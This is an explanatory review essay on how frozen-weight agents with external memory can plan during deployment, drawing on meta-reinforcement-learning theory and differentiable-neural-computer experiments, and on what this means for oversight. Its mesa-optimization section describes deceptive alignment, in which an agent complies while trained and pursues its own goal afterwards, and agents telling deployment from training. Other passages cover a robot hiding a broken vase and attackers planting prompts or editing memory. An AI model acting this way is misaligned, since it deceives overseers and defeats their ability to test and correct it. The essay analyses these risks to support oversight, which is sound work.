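# Planning at deployment by trained agents with external memory, and what it means for oversight

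## What it means for a trained agent to plan while in use

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Developers usually produce one in two stages. During training, an algorithm adjusts the agent's internal numbers until its choices score well. At deployment, developers put the agent to work, and in most cases the adjusting stops. Even with its internal numbers fixed, an agent that can store information and read it back can learn facts about a place it has never been in, and use them to work out a course of action that never came up in training. This makes oversight harder for the people responsible for the agent's conduct, because much of the testing happens before deployment and the agent stores the information afterwards.

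*Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a household robot. A new owner switches it on and asks it to clean the bathroom. On the way, it notes where the clothes hampers are, which makes the laundry quicker later. The robot is an aspiration, but the paper's experiments used simulated navigation.

Suppose, to fill in their example, that the robot's first task takes it from the hall along a corridor to the bathroom, and it records that a bedroom off the corridor has a hamper in it. Its second task is to carry dirty plates from the hall through the living room to the kitchen. It records another door in the living room, with the same hamper visible behind it, and a washing machine in a utility room off the kitchen. The third task is the laundry. The robot finds the hamper using the record from its first task, and then has to take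 the clothes to the machine. The route it knows takes five moves: corridor, hall, living room, kitchen, utility room. Going straight from the bedroom into the living room takes only three, and the robot goes that way even though it has never been through that door.

### The policy and its frozen weights

The policy is the part of the agent that chooses its actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the textbook definition, a mapping from the state of the environment to the probability of choosing each possible action. That definition works if the agent knows the state of the environment, but the robot's camera shows only one room at a time, and the robot has to get everything else from its own history. For agents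 like this one, the policy is better understood as the trained function that turns what the agent has observed and stored into its next action.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this out for agents built on large language models, which are networks trained to continue text:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

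At step $t$, the policy $\pi$ receives the new input $x_t$, the current goals $g_t$ and whatever the reading procedure $\mathcal{R}$ fetches from the memory $M_t$, which is everything the agent has stored at that point. The policy outputs an action $a_t$. The writing procedure $\mathcal{U}$ then produces the next memory, $M_{t+1}$, from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. The memory can change at each step, but the policy's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed.

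$\theta$ stands for the weights, the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training algorithms adjust them when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). An agent's weights are frozen if nothing changes them after training ends.

A trained agent's weights are normally frozen at deployment. *Position* (2026) observes that reinforcement-learning agents typically stop learning once deployed, and argues that they should continue because the world keeps changing and many of them still receive a usable reward signal, such as whether a passenger completed the ride or a programmer accepted the suggestion. Part of the case for freezing is administrative. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that a released model comes with a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, outside approval.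 These all apply to one specific set of weights, so they no longer describe the model if an operator changes its weights.

External memory can change an agent's behaviour even though the model file stays identical and the paperwork stays formally valid, which ought to concern a reviewer.

### Three requirements for planning

An agent can store facts without planning. A robot could record the hamper's location and simply go back to it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard to study a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The paper defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent does decision-time planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

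On the laundry task, forming plans means putting together the corridor route and the living-room route. Evaluating them means predicting that the corridor route takes five moves and the living-room route three. Influence means that the robot goes through the new door because of that comparison. Planning requires all three. A robot with a trained habit of retracing its steps would finish the laundry without comparing routes. Another might write out both routes, mark the shorter one as better, and walk down the corridor anyway, in which case the written plan had no effect on its route.

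Older definitions in reinforcement learning required an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts what the environment will do next. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing system that searches through a learned model of its game. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. They point out that this is close to how classical AI and neuroscience already use the word "planning". They also exclude "background planning", where an agent uses a world model to improve its policy during training, before it is in use.

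The weak point is the word "somehow", because an agent with enough good habits can look exactly like a planner. Bush and colleagues raise this doubt about their own network before testing it. Ritter and colleagues use "planning" only for choices based on predictions of events the agent has not yet experienced. This helps a little, because the robot's three-move route joins pieces from two different errands and so can't be a replay. But a crude rule such as "prefer any door that faces the kitchen" would have produced the same route, so watching the robot does not settle whether it planned. Somebody has to find the plan, either inside the network or in what the agent has written down, and then check whether the robot takes a different route when the plan is changed.

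### Where an agent can keep information

That search depends on where the plan could be. There are five possible places, and an overseer can learn much more from some than from others.

| Place | Who writes to it | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The training algorithm | Until someone retrains or edits the model | Not directly |
| Recurrent state | The network, at every step | Usually until the episode or request ends | Not without special tools |
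| Context window | Users, developers, tools and the model itself | Until the session ends or software trims the text | Yes |
| External memory | The agent, or a fixed rule in the software around it | Across tasks and restarts, until something deletes it | Yes if it holds text, no if it holds only vectors |
| Marks in the environment | The agent, often as a side effect, and anyone else present | As long as nobody disturbs them | Yes, if the person realises what they are |

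**Weights** hold the robot's general knowledge, for example that hampers tend to be in bedrooms. The robot can recall this knowledge quickly, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that changing weights takes a lot of computation and can overwrite or distort what the model learned before.

**Recurrent state** is the set of internal numbers a network carries from one step to the next. In the Sokoban network, the main part is three layers of 8 × 8 × 32 values, or 6,144 numbers. Nobody can see a route by looking at these numbers, so Bush and colleagues had to train probes, small classifiers that each read one piece of information out of a network's internal numbers. Language models have something comparable in the intermediate values they compute while processing a request, which Huang and colleagues describe as working state that the system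 typically discards when the request ends.

**The context window** is the text a language model takes in when it produces its next output. Many sources add to it. When the model calls a tool, *Memorix* (2026) explains, the harness (the software that handles the model's tools, memory and repeated calls) runs the tool and appends the result to the window. The window is readable, but a long task eventually outgrows it, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) adds that models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near the ends. Harnesses deal with the overflow by summarising, and every summary loses something. Du gives the hypothetical example of an instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly", which is gone by the third round of summaries, and says it mirrors problems that people have reported with long-running assistants. *Externalization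 in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that half-finished plans also disappear when the window resets, unless the agent has stored them elsewhere.

**External memory** is storage outside the network's weights that the agent can write to and read from while it acts. Examples include the robot's record of rooms and doors, and the notes and plan files of language-model agents. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) notes that this memory persists after a conversation ends or the system restarts.

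External memory is often readable, but not always. Huang and colleagues describe text records that a person could open and follow. The agent that Ritter and colleagues built stores one entry per step. Each entry is a string of numbers encoding the current view, the last action and the view before it, so an overseer could copy the entire store and still not understand it.

Du thinks the most important question about an agent's memory, and perhaps the least discussed, is what controls its contents. A fixed rule may decide what to store, such as a summary after a set number of turns. The model may instead decide because its instructions say it can, or training may have shaped how it decides. A fixed rule is the easiest to predict. If training shaped the decision, an overseer who reads the memory is reading what the learned policy selected.

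*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues against calling stored notes memory, because they change only the text in front of the model and not the model itself, so what the agent knows through them can never exceed what fits in its context window. This has some force as a point about capability. For oversight, the label matters much less than how the notes affect behaviour, which both sides agree on. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) states that, in agents generally, memory changes behaviour through what the agent retrieves, with no update to the weights. Inspecting the weights will therefore not reveal a note, and a note that the agent never retrieves does nothing.

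People often forget that marks in the environment can serve as memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. In their example, a reader who sees a folded page corner knows that the page was once unfolded and that she stopped there. They trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Agents with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path on the floor collected more reward than agents with 64 and no path. In another experiment, the agent's own movements left a trail that slowly faded. The trail helped at nearly every agent size, but the evidence that it substituted for the agent's own capacity was statistically significant at only one of the five sizes. Nothing in the reward encouraged leaving a trail.

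These agents were still updating their weights, so the result does not show that a frozen agent would use its own marks. It is plausible that one would, because ants follow pheromone trails and researchers usually model them as simple creatures with fixed policies. For the robot, a mark might be a door it left open. In a house with people, an open door does not guarantee that the robot opened it, so the door does not meet the strict definition. It could still affect which way the robot goes, and an auditor who reads only the memory file would miss that effect.

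### What the robot learned, and when

Training and use each supplied part of the laundry trip. Training supplied the general knowledge of houses, the practice of recording doors and hampers, and the ability to compare routes. A second robot in another house, running a copy of the same weights, would have all of these but no information about the bedroom in the first house. The first robot would be in the same position if its record were erased. If the second robot were given the first robot's record, it would plan competently, but for the first robot's house instead of its own.

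So the agent needed both the procedure it learned in training and the facts it gathered during use to plan the three-move route. Ritter and colleagues describe their approach in similar terms, with the agent learning to explore and plan beforehand and recording information about the new environment outside its weights. Training across many environments so that an agent can adapt to a new one without weight changes is known as learning to learn, or meta-reinforcement learning. The process that the trained policy runs during use is called its inner procedure. Overseers care about this procedure in large part because nobody has to write it by hand.

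### Where overseers meet the agent

People can oversee an agent by supervising its training, testing it before release, and monitoring it while it runs. Governance documents divide oversight in roughly the same way. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage. The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sorts ten principles under design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring.

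Only run-time monitoring gives access to the memory state the robot is actually acting on.

Trainers see many memory states, but these come from the training houses. Trainers can still shape a robot's habits of writing and reading memory, for instance by rewarding accurate records or penalising it for writing down overheard conversations.

Testers can go further and load a memory before the test starts, but they have to choose which one. A record of just thirty yes-or-no facts about a house has $2^{30}$ possible states, a little over a billion. Testers can sample from these, and most differences between records (such as the colour of the towels) will not affect what the robot does. But testers have to guess which differences matter, and outsiders may be trying to plant exactly those. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that attackers injected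 malicious prompts into working AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025, and points out that tests before release could not have shown this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. It explains that such tests miss much of the complexity of real tasks. That would be true even of agents without memory, and memory adds to the gap.

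According to *The Watchtower Imperative*, fewer than half of organisations actively monitor their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do. Monitoring also doesn't necessarily cover an agent's memory. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names three kinds of information used to monitor the most advanced systems: data on how others integrate and use the model, usage data from particular applications, and reports of impacts and incidents. A robot's record of doors and hampers would be part of the application data, but only if someone collected it.

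When the record is in plain text, the owner can read that the robot plans to go through the living-room door, and stop it if the baby is asleep in there. But the same record can also lead the robot into situations that no tester set up, and a false entry will keep misleading it on later errands until something corrects it. The evidence has to show how far tests of the frozen weights let an overseer predict the agent's behavior once its memory has filled up, and whether reading that memory while the agent works is enough to catch what the tests miss.

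## Theory: why training with memory can produce a second learning or planning process

The laundry robot found its way around a house it had never seen, using a procedure that no programmer wrote. Researchers have had a fairly good account of how ordinary training can produce such a procedure since November 2016, when two groups published nearly the same idea. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, each trained a recurrent network on many related tasks until it could learn a new task with its weights frozen. The name RL² refers to one reinforcement-learning (RL) algorithm producing another. The training algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks, and this produces an inner procedure that works quickly through changes in the network's activity.

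### The objective

For the robot, a task is a house. Training draws houses from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and in each house the robot runs $n$ errands before it moves on. Duan and colleagues call one errand an episode and the whole stay a trial. The setup fits in two lines:

$$M_{t+1} = g_\theta(M_t,\ o_{t+1},\ a_t,\ r_t), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid M_{t+1})$$

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

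The symbols follow Du's equations, except that $o$ is whatever the robot observes and the memory update $g$ uses the same trained weights $\theta$ as the policy. Training searches for the weights that give the highest expected total reward, averaged over houses $\tau$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less, and $H$ is the last step of the trial.

Only the memory changes within a trial. It carries over from one errand to the next and resets in each new house. Wang and colleagues express the same idea without a symbol for memory, by writing the action as a function of everything the agent has observed, done and received since the task began.

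Because that sum covers all $n$ errands, a minute spent looking behind doors on the first can save a minute or more on the third, so training favours weights that make the robot look around early. If the sum covered a single errand, looking behind doors would only waste time. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, likewise describes the trade-off between exploring and exploiting in RL² as implicit in the objective. Exploration therefore needs no reward of its own, and an auditor who read the robot's reward function would find points for clean clothes but nothing about opening doors.

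### When an inner procedure appears

The main condition, given by Duan and colleagues, is that different tasks must need different strategies. If the hamper were in the same corner of every training house, training could store that location in the weights, and the agent would not need its memory to find the hamper.

The robot also must not know in advance which house it is in. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical review from DeepMind, explains that training draws a task at random and hides its identity, so the network can improve its score only by using what has happened so far. To do this, the network needs feedback. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's inputs and changed nothing else, it performed at chance.

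The memory must last through the task, start from the same state each time and be large enough to hold whatever matters about the past. The network must also be able to represent a good procedure, and training must find it. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the trained network approximates the best possible strategy when these last two conditions hold. Ortega and colleagues rightly call it a very strong assumption that training finds the optimum, since real training usually stops short of it.

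*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that these conditions are close to the default. Agents usually see the results of their actions, reward usually comes from things they can see, and useful agents usually have some memory. Even solving a single maze is a set of tasks if the agent starts from a random square or acts partly at random, because the policy then has to handle many different histories. The post admits this last argument is somewhat pedantic.

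Ortega and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more formally. They consider an agent that has a finite number of memory states and learns from one endless stream of data, updating its weights on a long window of the past. Because its memory states are finite, the agent must return to at least one of them over and over. Each time, it starts a new stretch of data with the same memory but with the world in a different condition, which amounts to drawing a new task from a distribution. They call this spontaneous meta-learning, and warn that designers can't easily control what the agent learns to learn.

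So a developer's assurance that it trained an agent on only one task is weak evidence that the agent has no inner procedure. But the argument doesn't show that such a procedure will work well, since an agent can meet every condition and still learn only a weak rule that adapts a little.

The memory does not have to be a recurrent state. A recurrent state is computed from the network's past inputs, so a model that rereads its complete transcript at every step can, in principle, recompute whatever a recurrent network would have stored. Randomness is the exception. An agent could draw a random number, keep it in its recurrent state, publish only a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble, and reveal the number later. A model with only the transcript could not do that unless the transcript included the random draw. For oversight, this means that a complete transcript contains everything a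 transcript-only model's adaptation depends on, whereas a recurrent agent's transcript may leave something out.

### What the memory ends up holding

Ortega and colleagues work through the simplest case, predicting tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2}$$

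Because the order of the tosses doesn't matter, a good predictor only needs to remember how many heads and how many tails it has seen. A small recurrent network was trained on runs of ten tosses without being told to count. When plotted, its internal states formed a lattice much like the one that counting would produce.

This is encouraging for reading an agent's memory, because theory predicted what would be in it. But training doesn't force the network to store only what it needs, and Ortega and colleagues note that runs from different starting weights can produce different internal arrangements. A tool for reading one agent's memory may therefore fail on a retrained copy. They also note that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises. An agent that trained on ten errands per house and has now run four hundred is acting on memory states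 that training never scored.

### The average over possible tasks

The case for planning begins with the step from predicting to acting. Ortega and colleagues take this step in two ways, which lead to different policies.

In one, an expert who knows which task the agent faces supplies the right action during training, and the agent learns to match it. The agent itself isn't told the task. The policy that comes out approximates

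$$\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t) \approx \sum_{\tau} P(a_t \mid \tau, h_t)\, P(\tau \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far. Each term takes the action that would be best if the task were $\tau$ and weights it by how probable $\tau$ is given the history. If the robot's record makes it 70% likely that the washing machine is off the kitchen and 30% likely that it is in the basement, the robot sets off for the kitchen 70% of the time. This rule is known as Thompson sampling.

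In the other case, the agent learns from reward alone, as the RL² agents do. The target is then the Bayes-optimal policy, which picks the action with the highest expected total future reward, assuming the agent chooses optimally afterwards. This policy takes into account the information an action will give the agent as well as the reward it will bring.

Conjecture bases its strongest argument for learned planning on the weighted average. One obvious way to compute it would be to imagine a few likely worlds, predict the consequences of different actions in each, and choose whatever does best overall, which closely resembles planning. Conjecture also notes that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum in one step, without imagining any worlds.

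It also mistakenly applies the formula to RL² agents, though the formula describes agents that copy an expert. Correcting this arguably helps the case for planning, because the Bayes-optimal target, unlike the weighted average, depends on looking ahead.

### A bandit with two pulls left

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among slot machines, called arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Suppose there are two arms, and at the start every win rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely for each. Arm A has one win and one loss. Nobody has tried arm B. Two pulls remain, and a win is worth 1.

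The coin formula, (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2), gives an estimated win rate of 2/4 for A and 1/2 for B, so the arms look equally good. The table shows what happens after each possible first pull.

| First pull | Result (each has probability 1/2) | Counts for A (wins–losses) | Counts for B (wins–losses) | Best second pull | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Win | 1–1 | 1–0 | B | 2/3 |
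| B | Loss | 1–1 | 0–1 | A | 1/2 |
| A | Win | 2–1 | 0–0 | A | 3/5 |
| A | Loss | 1–2 | 0–0 | B | 1/2 |

Adding the first pull to the average of the possible second pulls gives

$$V(B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{13}{12} \approx 1.083$$

$$V(A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{21}{20} = 1.05$$

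B is the better first pull, by about 0.033 wins. Both arms are equally likely to win on the first pull, so the whole advantage comes from information. One result changes the estimate for an untried arm more than it changes the estimate for an arm that already has two results.

The Bayes-optimal policy always pulls B first, but Thompson sampling starts with each arm half the time, because B is the better arm in exactly half of the possible cases. If it samples the same way on the second pull, it can expect about 1.022 wins, compared with 1 for pulling at random.

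With its weights frozen, the policy pulls B again after a win and switches to A after a loss. The only difference between the two cases is whether the stored counts for B are 1–0 or 0–1, so someone who could edit that entry would control the second pull without changing the model.

Working out the table by hand is planning in the full sense, but the trained policy needs only the answer. For two pulls, it could have learned a short list of which arm to choose for each set of counts. For a longer game, the list would be too long for the network to store. With a hundred pulls and two arms, there are about 4.4 million combinations of counts at which the agent might have to choose, and the bandit network that Wang and colleagues used had 48 recurrent units and roughly ten thousand weights.

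That still doesn't show that the network looks ahead, because a simple rule can make the same choice without doing so. UCB1, one of the hand-written methods that Duan and colleagues used for comparison, adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms with fewer pulls, and picks the arm with the highest total. It doesn't calculate what the next pull might reveal, but it would also choose B first in the two-pull example. A policy can get the benefit of looking ahead without doing so if training has already built that benefit into its rule.

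Other results narrow the gap but do not close it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that trained networks behave like the theoretical ideal and share some of its computational structure. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that training without a world model can produce behaviour typical of agents that have one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which its internal activity has to encode. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to settings with hidden information and chance, where memory matters most.

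If the proofs apply to a given agent, an overseer knows to look for a world model inside it. The 2025 paper includes a procedure for recovering that model, though the procedure needs to scale better. But planning requires more than a world model. The agent could use the model to compare routes, or training could have turned the same knowledge into habits.

The Bayes-optimal ideal also has a flaw that matters for oversight. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents act in unfamiliar situations as if they already knew the odds. If someone rigged every untried machine to lose, the bandit agent would keep trying new ones, because untried machines won half the time on average in training. It has no separate response to situations unlike those in its training. The paper proposes changes to training that make agents sensitive to this kind of ignorance. Ortega and colleagues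 similarly suggest adjusting the mix of training tasks according to how the agent performs.

### Whether this is learning at all

Some researchers think that talk of inner learning algorithms makes an ordinary fact sound strange, namely that a policy's actions depend on its observations. A good policy for an unknown bandit has to choose based on the results it has seen, just as a program that plays the video game Pong has to move the paddle based on where it sees the ball. Nobody says that the Pong program has developed a second learning algorithm. On this view, the bandit results are what one would expect, given what the best policy must do.

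The main reply is that a training algorithm can change the weights only after the agent has acted and received the result. So if acting well requires information that appears during the task, the policy has to extract and use that information itself.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because training could in principle update the weights after every step, and the weights could then store anything the memory carries to the next step. Memory still has a practical advantage. Weight updates are small and local, so they are a poor way to keep a tally, whereas a memory can change its count for arm B from 0–0 to 1–0 in one update. The inner procedure can also specialise. A general training algorithm has to work for everything, while a procedure that only deals with houses can assume that houses have doors.

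For an agent with frozen weights the argument about updates hardly matters, because no updates are coming.

Sceptics are right that there is no obvious point at which a good model becomes a learner. A weather predictor that has learned that rain tends to follow rain will raise its forecast of rain after one wet day. This looks like learning from a single example, but the predictor is only applying a fact about weather stored in its weights. If wet and dry days alternate in some periods and long wet spells are the rule in others, the predictor also has to identify which pattern it is in. As more patterns are added, a general procedure for finding patterns eventually becomes simpler than a list of them.

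If the sceptics are right, adaptation alone shouldn't alarm an overseer, who should treat the memory as another input to test. But knowing that the action is some function of the memory helps very little when the function is complicated and the memory has billions of possible states.

### A search with an objective of its own

A more serious worry is that the inner procedure might pursue an objective other than the one the developers rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained model that is itself an optimizer is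 a mesa-optimizer.

They give a simple model of when training would produce one. Measure search effort in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ different tasks, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on making a policy that does $x$ bits of searching for itself in every task, and share out the rest as ready-made habits:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

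One more bit of search by the policy adds a full bit in every task and takes away $f'(x)/N$ bits of habits, so it is worthwhile as long as $f'(x)$ is less than $N$. With only one house to learn, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than one bit of training effort. With ten thousand houses, it is worthwhile even if it takes several thousand. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it seems right that more varied tasks favour search, and they also favour learning to learn.

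"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) suggests that memory also makes a learned optimizer more likely, because a policy that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation. The paper's extreme case is a network that keeps information from one episode to the next, which it describes as completely hypothetical. That was a little odd even then, since RL² agents carried their state between episodes of the same trial. The description is now out of date, because language-model agents keep notes across sessions.

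A mesa-optimizer's objective is whatever happened to score well in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose actual goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. In the training houses, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so it cleans well. In a new house, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Another robot wants there to be as little stuff in the world as possible, and cleans only because it mistakenly believes that dirt vanishes when vacuumed. Once it learns better, it stops cleaning. With external memory, the robot could store that correction as a note in its fortieth week of use, long after the tests, with its weights unchanged.

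The most serious case is called deceptive alignment. In one example, developers reward an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B. The agent plays two rounds during training and three afterward. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training rounds and then switches, it reaches B three times. To act this way, the agent needs a goal that extends past changes to its weights, some understanding of what training rewards, and an expectation that training will end. In the example, the agent has all three by assumption.

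Hubinger and colleagues treat memory that lasts across episodes as an important special case here. Training gradually corrects the agent's goal, while the agent gradually works out what objective it is being trained on. Memory helps the agent do this faster, because it can build on earlier thinking between weight updates. They also list access to more memories, or to the kind of memories that only form later, among the differences that might let such an agent tell deployment from training.

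The practical advice for overseers would be to test agents with memories as long and realistic as those they will have in deployment. Some differences will remain, because an agent has to meet new situations to be of much use. The argument also has a gap at its first step, since evidence that a policy adapts to new tasks does not show that it searches. The paper acknowledges that it is speculative, gives no estimate of how likely mesa-optimizers are, and says that the systems of its day did not produce dangerous ones.

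That last point has led some researchers to separate search from control. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by repeatedly measuring and reacting, without comparing possible futures. A learned bandit procedure could work the same way, with a tally and a rule for acting on it, and so could a fair amount of what people describe as inner optimization. A pure controller can't plan to mislead anyone, because it doesn't model what they will do. It would fall outside Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

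This is reassuring up to a point, but a procedure that learns from reward is much more flexible than a thermostat. It can improve in situations nobody foresaw and arrive at behaviour nobody tested. If the agent learned to repeat whatever earned approval last time, and last time that was hiding a broken vase, it can become a problem without searching for anything. An overseer who has ruled out search inside the network has excluded one route to bad conduct, but still has to examine what the stored experience will make the agent do.

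### Whether planning will emerge as agents grow

Conjecture predicts that planning will emerge in scaled-up agents of the RL² kind. Besides the formula, its reasons are that some agents without a built-in planner already behave as if they plan, and that the human prefrontal cortex, which has a large role in planning, seems to run something like RL². It calls all of these weak indications. The brain evidence is especially hard to use because a brain contains much besides an RL²-like system.

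The opposing view is that planning good enough to be dangerous will need machinery that people write deliberately. It holds that agents without this machinery might plan a little, but not well enough to cooperate while observed and act against their developers later. If people write a planner in, the system could still build its own harmful planner, but that would be the sort of mistake human engineers make, and perhaps avoidable by the same means, such as having the system study how such projects fail. Defenders of this view hold it as a hunch and concede that evolution is an obvious counterexample, since it produced people without a planning module in its code.

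Those who favor letting planning emerge from training argue that general methods with a lot of computation have often beaten methods designed by hand, so a learned planner may well be better than a hand-coded one. A middle position is to build networks whose design strongly encourages planning without forcing it, and then let them learn to plan.

If dangerous planning needs code written for that purpose, an overseer can read the source code, list the components that generate or score plans, and concentrate on those. If planning can emerge without such code, its absence doesn't rule out planning, and the overseer has to look inside the network. Language-model agents fall between these cases because people write the harness that provides a plan file, but the model's ability to fill it in sensibly comes from training.

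Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if developers build an explicit planner into a system, the system gains less from learning a hidden one during training. The overseer would then have a known place to look for plans. But developers would often still have to train the part that judges which plans are good, and its judgement could be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

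## Experiments on small agents trained with memory

Theory doesn't settle whether a particular agent will learn to plan in training or only learn habits that score nearly as well. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind began publishing experiments on small networks with memory, using puzzles and maps simple enough that they could work out the best answer and compare the agent's choices with it.

### A network with a memory matrix

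*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced the differentiable neural computer. It connects a recurrent network, called the controller, to an external memory. The memory is a matrix $M$ with $N$ rows, each of which can hold $W$ numbers. "Differentiable" means that every read and write is a smooth calculation, so the training algorithm can trace a wrong answer back to the write behind it and adjust the controller's weights. The controller can therefore learn what to store without being told.

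Each write erases and then adds:

$$M_t[i,j] = M_{t-1}[i,j]\,\bigl(1 - w_t[i]\,e_t[j]\bigr) + w_t[i]\,v_t[j]$$

The weighting $w_t[i]$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the write applies to row $i$. The vector $e_t$ picks the columns to erase, and $v_t$ holds the numbers to add. Suppose a row holds (0.8, 0.3), and the controller erases the first column and adds −0.5 to it. With a weighting of 1, the row becomes (−0.5, 0.3). With a weighting of 0.5, the first number becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.15, a blend of the old record and the new one. Someone who reads a copy of the matrix may therefore find rows that match no single event.

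A read returns a weighted sum of the rows, and the controller has several ways to set the weights. Content lookup compares a key $k$, which the controller produces, with every row:

$$C[i] = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\cos(k, M[i])\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\beta\,\cos(k, M[j])\bigr)}$$

Rows that resemble the key get more weight, and a large $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the best match. The key can be incomplete. In one test, the controller produced a key that gave the origin, Oxford Circus, and the line, Central eastbound, but no destination. The best-matching row held the whole connection, so the controller read the missing destination, Tottenham Court Road, from it.

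The controller can also step through its memories in the order it wrote them by following temporal links, a separate record of that order. An allocation mechanism tracks how much each row is in use and directs new records to free rows. To change an existing record, the controller can find its row by content and write to it.

Graves and colleagues trained a network with 256 rows of memory, then varied the number of rows without retraining. The network used the available rows to handle larger maps. An operator could likewise enlarge an agent's memory after its approval without changing the weights, and the testers would have seen the agent only with the smaller memory.

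### Finding a way through the London Underground

Graves and colleagues trained these networks on random maps and tested them, with no further training, on the central part of the London Underground. The network received the map as 84 connections, each giving a station, the next station and the line, and stored each connection in its own row of memory.

On traversal questions, the network received a starting station and a list of lines to follow, and had to name the stations along the way. It got 98.8% of seven-step journeys right. The best LSTM (long short-term memory network, a standard recurrent network with no external memory) that the researchers tried reached only 37% on the first and easiest lesson of the traversal training, after almost two million examples.

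Traversal requires no planning because the question gives the route. In the shortest-path test, the network received only the two ends of the journey and had ten computing steps before it had to answer. It found a shortest route for 55.3% of the four-step journeys. If errors at each step were independent, that would be about 86% accuracy per step, compared with about 99.8% in traversal. A network can hold a correct map and still plan badly, so an overseer who checks only the map will miss many errors.

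The 55.3% is still far above chance. With three connections out of each station, for instance, a random walk would follow a given four-step route about once in 81 tries. A visualisation suggested that the network explored outwards from both ends until the two searches met. During training, an optimal planner supplied the correct next step, including after some of the network's own mistakes, so the network did not discover this method from reward. The result shows that a network can learn to compute routes from its memory when it has correct answers to copy.

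### A decision stored before the move

Graves and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on a block puzzle, without showing it correct moves. The board had three columns and up to six numbered blocks, and each move took the top block from one column and put it on another. Before moving any blocks, the network received up to ten goals, each with a letter and up to six constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It then received one of the letters at random and earned reward for satisfying that goal's constraints.

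Graves and colleagues tested whether the network worked out its moves before the letter came up, or only stored the goals and worked out its moves afterward. For each of 800 episodes, they identified the memory rows that the network read when the letter came up. They then took the contents of those rows from just after the network wrote the goal, up to 60 steps before its first move. A probe trained on those contents predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing from how often the network made each move.

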